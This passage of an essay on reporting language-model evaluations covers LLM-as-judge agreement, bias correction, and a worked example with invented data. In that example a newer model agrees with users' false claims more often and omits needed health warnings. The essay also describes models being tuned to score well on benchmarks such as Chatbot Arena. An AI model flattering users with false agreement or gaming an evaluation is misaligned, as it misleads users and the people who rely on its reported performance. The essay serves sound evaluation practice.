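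The judge in this example agreed closely with the human scores, at 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect. In Arawjo's simulations, false alarms were often most common when agreement was this close, though many researchers would consider it close enough to use the judge's scores uncorrected. For ratings on a five-point scale, the risk peaked at an agreement of 0.80 to 0.90, probably because a small, consistent bias can look statistically certain when the judge has little random error. For yes-or-no verdicts, higher agreement lowered the risk, but false alarms could still occur 37% of the time at an agreement of 0.81.

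The number of human verdicts that the judge saves depends on *ρ*, the correlation between its verdicts and the human ones. The *n* human verdicts are worth about as much as

$$\frac{n}{1 - \rho^2\,(1 - n/N)}$$

verdicts without the judge. With 100 human verdicts on 805 pairs and a *ρ*² of 0.4, this is 154. Arawjo suggests aiming for at least 0.4 and giving up on the judge below 0.2. He also recommends at least 30 human verdicts for each condition, from pairs that nobody used to tune the judge. His checklist for publication includes the judge's exact version and instructions, how researchers chose the pairs for people to judge, and how well the two sets of verdicts agree.

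The correction moves the result toward what people would have said, not toward the truth.

### A worked example

All the data in this example are invented. A team trains a model on preferences and compares it with the previous version on 800 prompts, using a language model as the judge. A typical abstract would say that the new model beats the old one with a win rate of 57.5%. The fuller report starts with the results by type of request:

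| Type of request | Prompts | Wins | Ties | Losses | Win rate | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 240 | 155 | 36 | 49 | 72.1% | ±5.1 |
| Factual questions | 200 | 100 | 32 | 68 | 58.0% | ±6.3 |
| Programming | 160 | 62 | 32 | 66 | 48.8% | ±6.9 |
| Personal advice | 120 | 59 | 20 | 41 | 57.5% | ±8.1 |
| Health | 80 | 18 | 12 | 50 | 30.0% | ±9.1 |
| All | 800 | 394 | 132 | 274 | 57.5% | ±3.1 |

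(The margins are slightly smaller than the formula for results without ties would give.)

The team had also listed six behaviors before the test and checked both models' answers for them. To see how the models handled false claims, it wrote 200 extra prompts in which the user makes one. To find factual errors, people checked the answers to 200 randomly chosen prompts.

| Behavior | Answers checked per model | Old model | New model | Change (points) |
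|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses headings or bullet points | 800 | 38.0% | 71.0% | +33.0 ± 3.9 |
| Refuses a harmless request | 800 | 6.0% | 2.0% | −4.0 ± 1.6 |
| Agrees with the user's false claim | 200 | 22.0% | 39.0% | +17.0 ± 7.1 |
| Makes a serious factual error | 200 | 9.0% | 10.5% | +1.5 ± 4.9 |
| Omits a needed warning about health | 80 | 10.0% | 27.5% | +17.5 ± 10.3 |
| Gives dangerous instructions | 800 | 0% | 0% | None seen |

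The five types of request and the first five behaviors make ten tests, so each result has to be significant at the 0.5% level. Six are significant at that level: the gain in writing, the loss in health, and the changes in formatting, refusals, agreement with false claims and missing warnings. The gain on factual questions would have been significant as a single test but isn't after the correction. Neither model gave dangerous instructions, but the true rate for each could be as high as 0.37%.

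Next, the judge marked how strongly it preferred each winner. It rated the new model's answer much better on 71 prompts and much worse on 96. That difference could be due to chance, but it is no evidence that the new model wins by larger margins than it loses.

Finally, people judged 100 of the 800 pairs, chosen at random. The judge had given the new model a win rate of 59% on these pairs, while the people gave it 53%. The corrected overall win rate is 57.5 + (53 − 59), or 51.5%. If the judge's verdicts and the people's correlate at 0.65, the margin of error is about 8 points, so people may not prefer the new model.

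The abstract would have led readers to expect a modest improvement in every area. According to the full results, the new model is much better at writing, by this judge's standards, and refuses fewer harmless requests, but it is worse on health questions and agrees with false claims much more often. The team could use the new model in a writing tool and keep the old one for everything else while working on the health answers. The missing warnings may explain the losses on health questions, but the team would have to restore the warnings and repeat the comparison to find out.

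Most of this costs little. At the prices in AlpacaEval's documentation, the automatic comparisons would cost less than $10 and the 100 human comparisons about $30. Fact-checking is the expensive part because of the labor it requires. At ten minutes per answer, checking 400 answers would take about 67 hours.

### Three objections

Readers with little time want one number, and so do developers who have to choose between fifty versions of a model. The policy specialists whom Reuel and colleagues interviewed all asked for clear takeaways. A report can provide this by printing the win rate first and the largest loss right after it. Readers can also use a table to calculate a win rate for their own mix of requests. For a clinic whose requests are 80% about health and 20% about writing, the new model's win rate in the example would be 0.8 × 30.0 + 0.2 × 72.1, or 38%. Developers can also choose a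 version without combining all the results into one number, for example by picking the one with the highest win rate among those that don't agree with false claims more often than the current model does.

The objection that categories are arbitrary is harder to answer. If the team in the example had put health questions under personal advice, the combined category would have had a win rate of 46.5% with a margin of 6.3 points, and the report would not have shown the loss on health. But a total is no less arbitrary. Burnell and colleagues point out that a plain average over the tasks in BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, gives a task about sports as much weight as one about causal reasoning. If researchers fix the categories in advance, they can't choose the most flattering ones afterwards. If they publish the result for every prompt, anyone who disagrees with the categories can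 group the results differently.

The last objection is that developers will train their models to do well on whatever a report measures. Bean and colleagues warn that this can happen even when no one intends to cheat, because researchers keep the methods that score well on a popular test. Win rates have the same weakness. Meta, for example, customized a version of Llama 4 Maverick for Chatbot Arena. Adding measures makes it harder to raise one at the expense of another unnoticed, but it may also draw attention away from behaviors the report doesn't measure. Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some test items secret. To do this and still announce a plan in advance, evaluators could deposit the full plan with an outside body and publish it only after the test.
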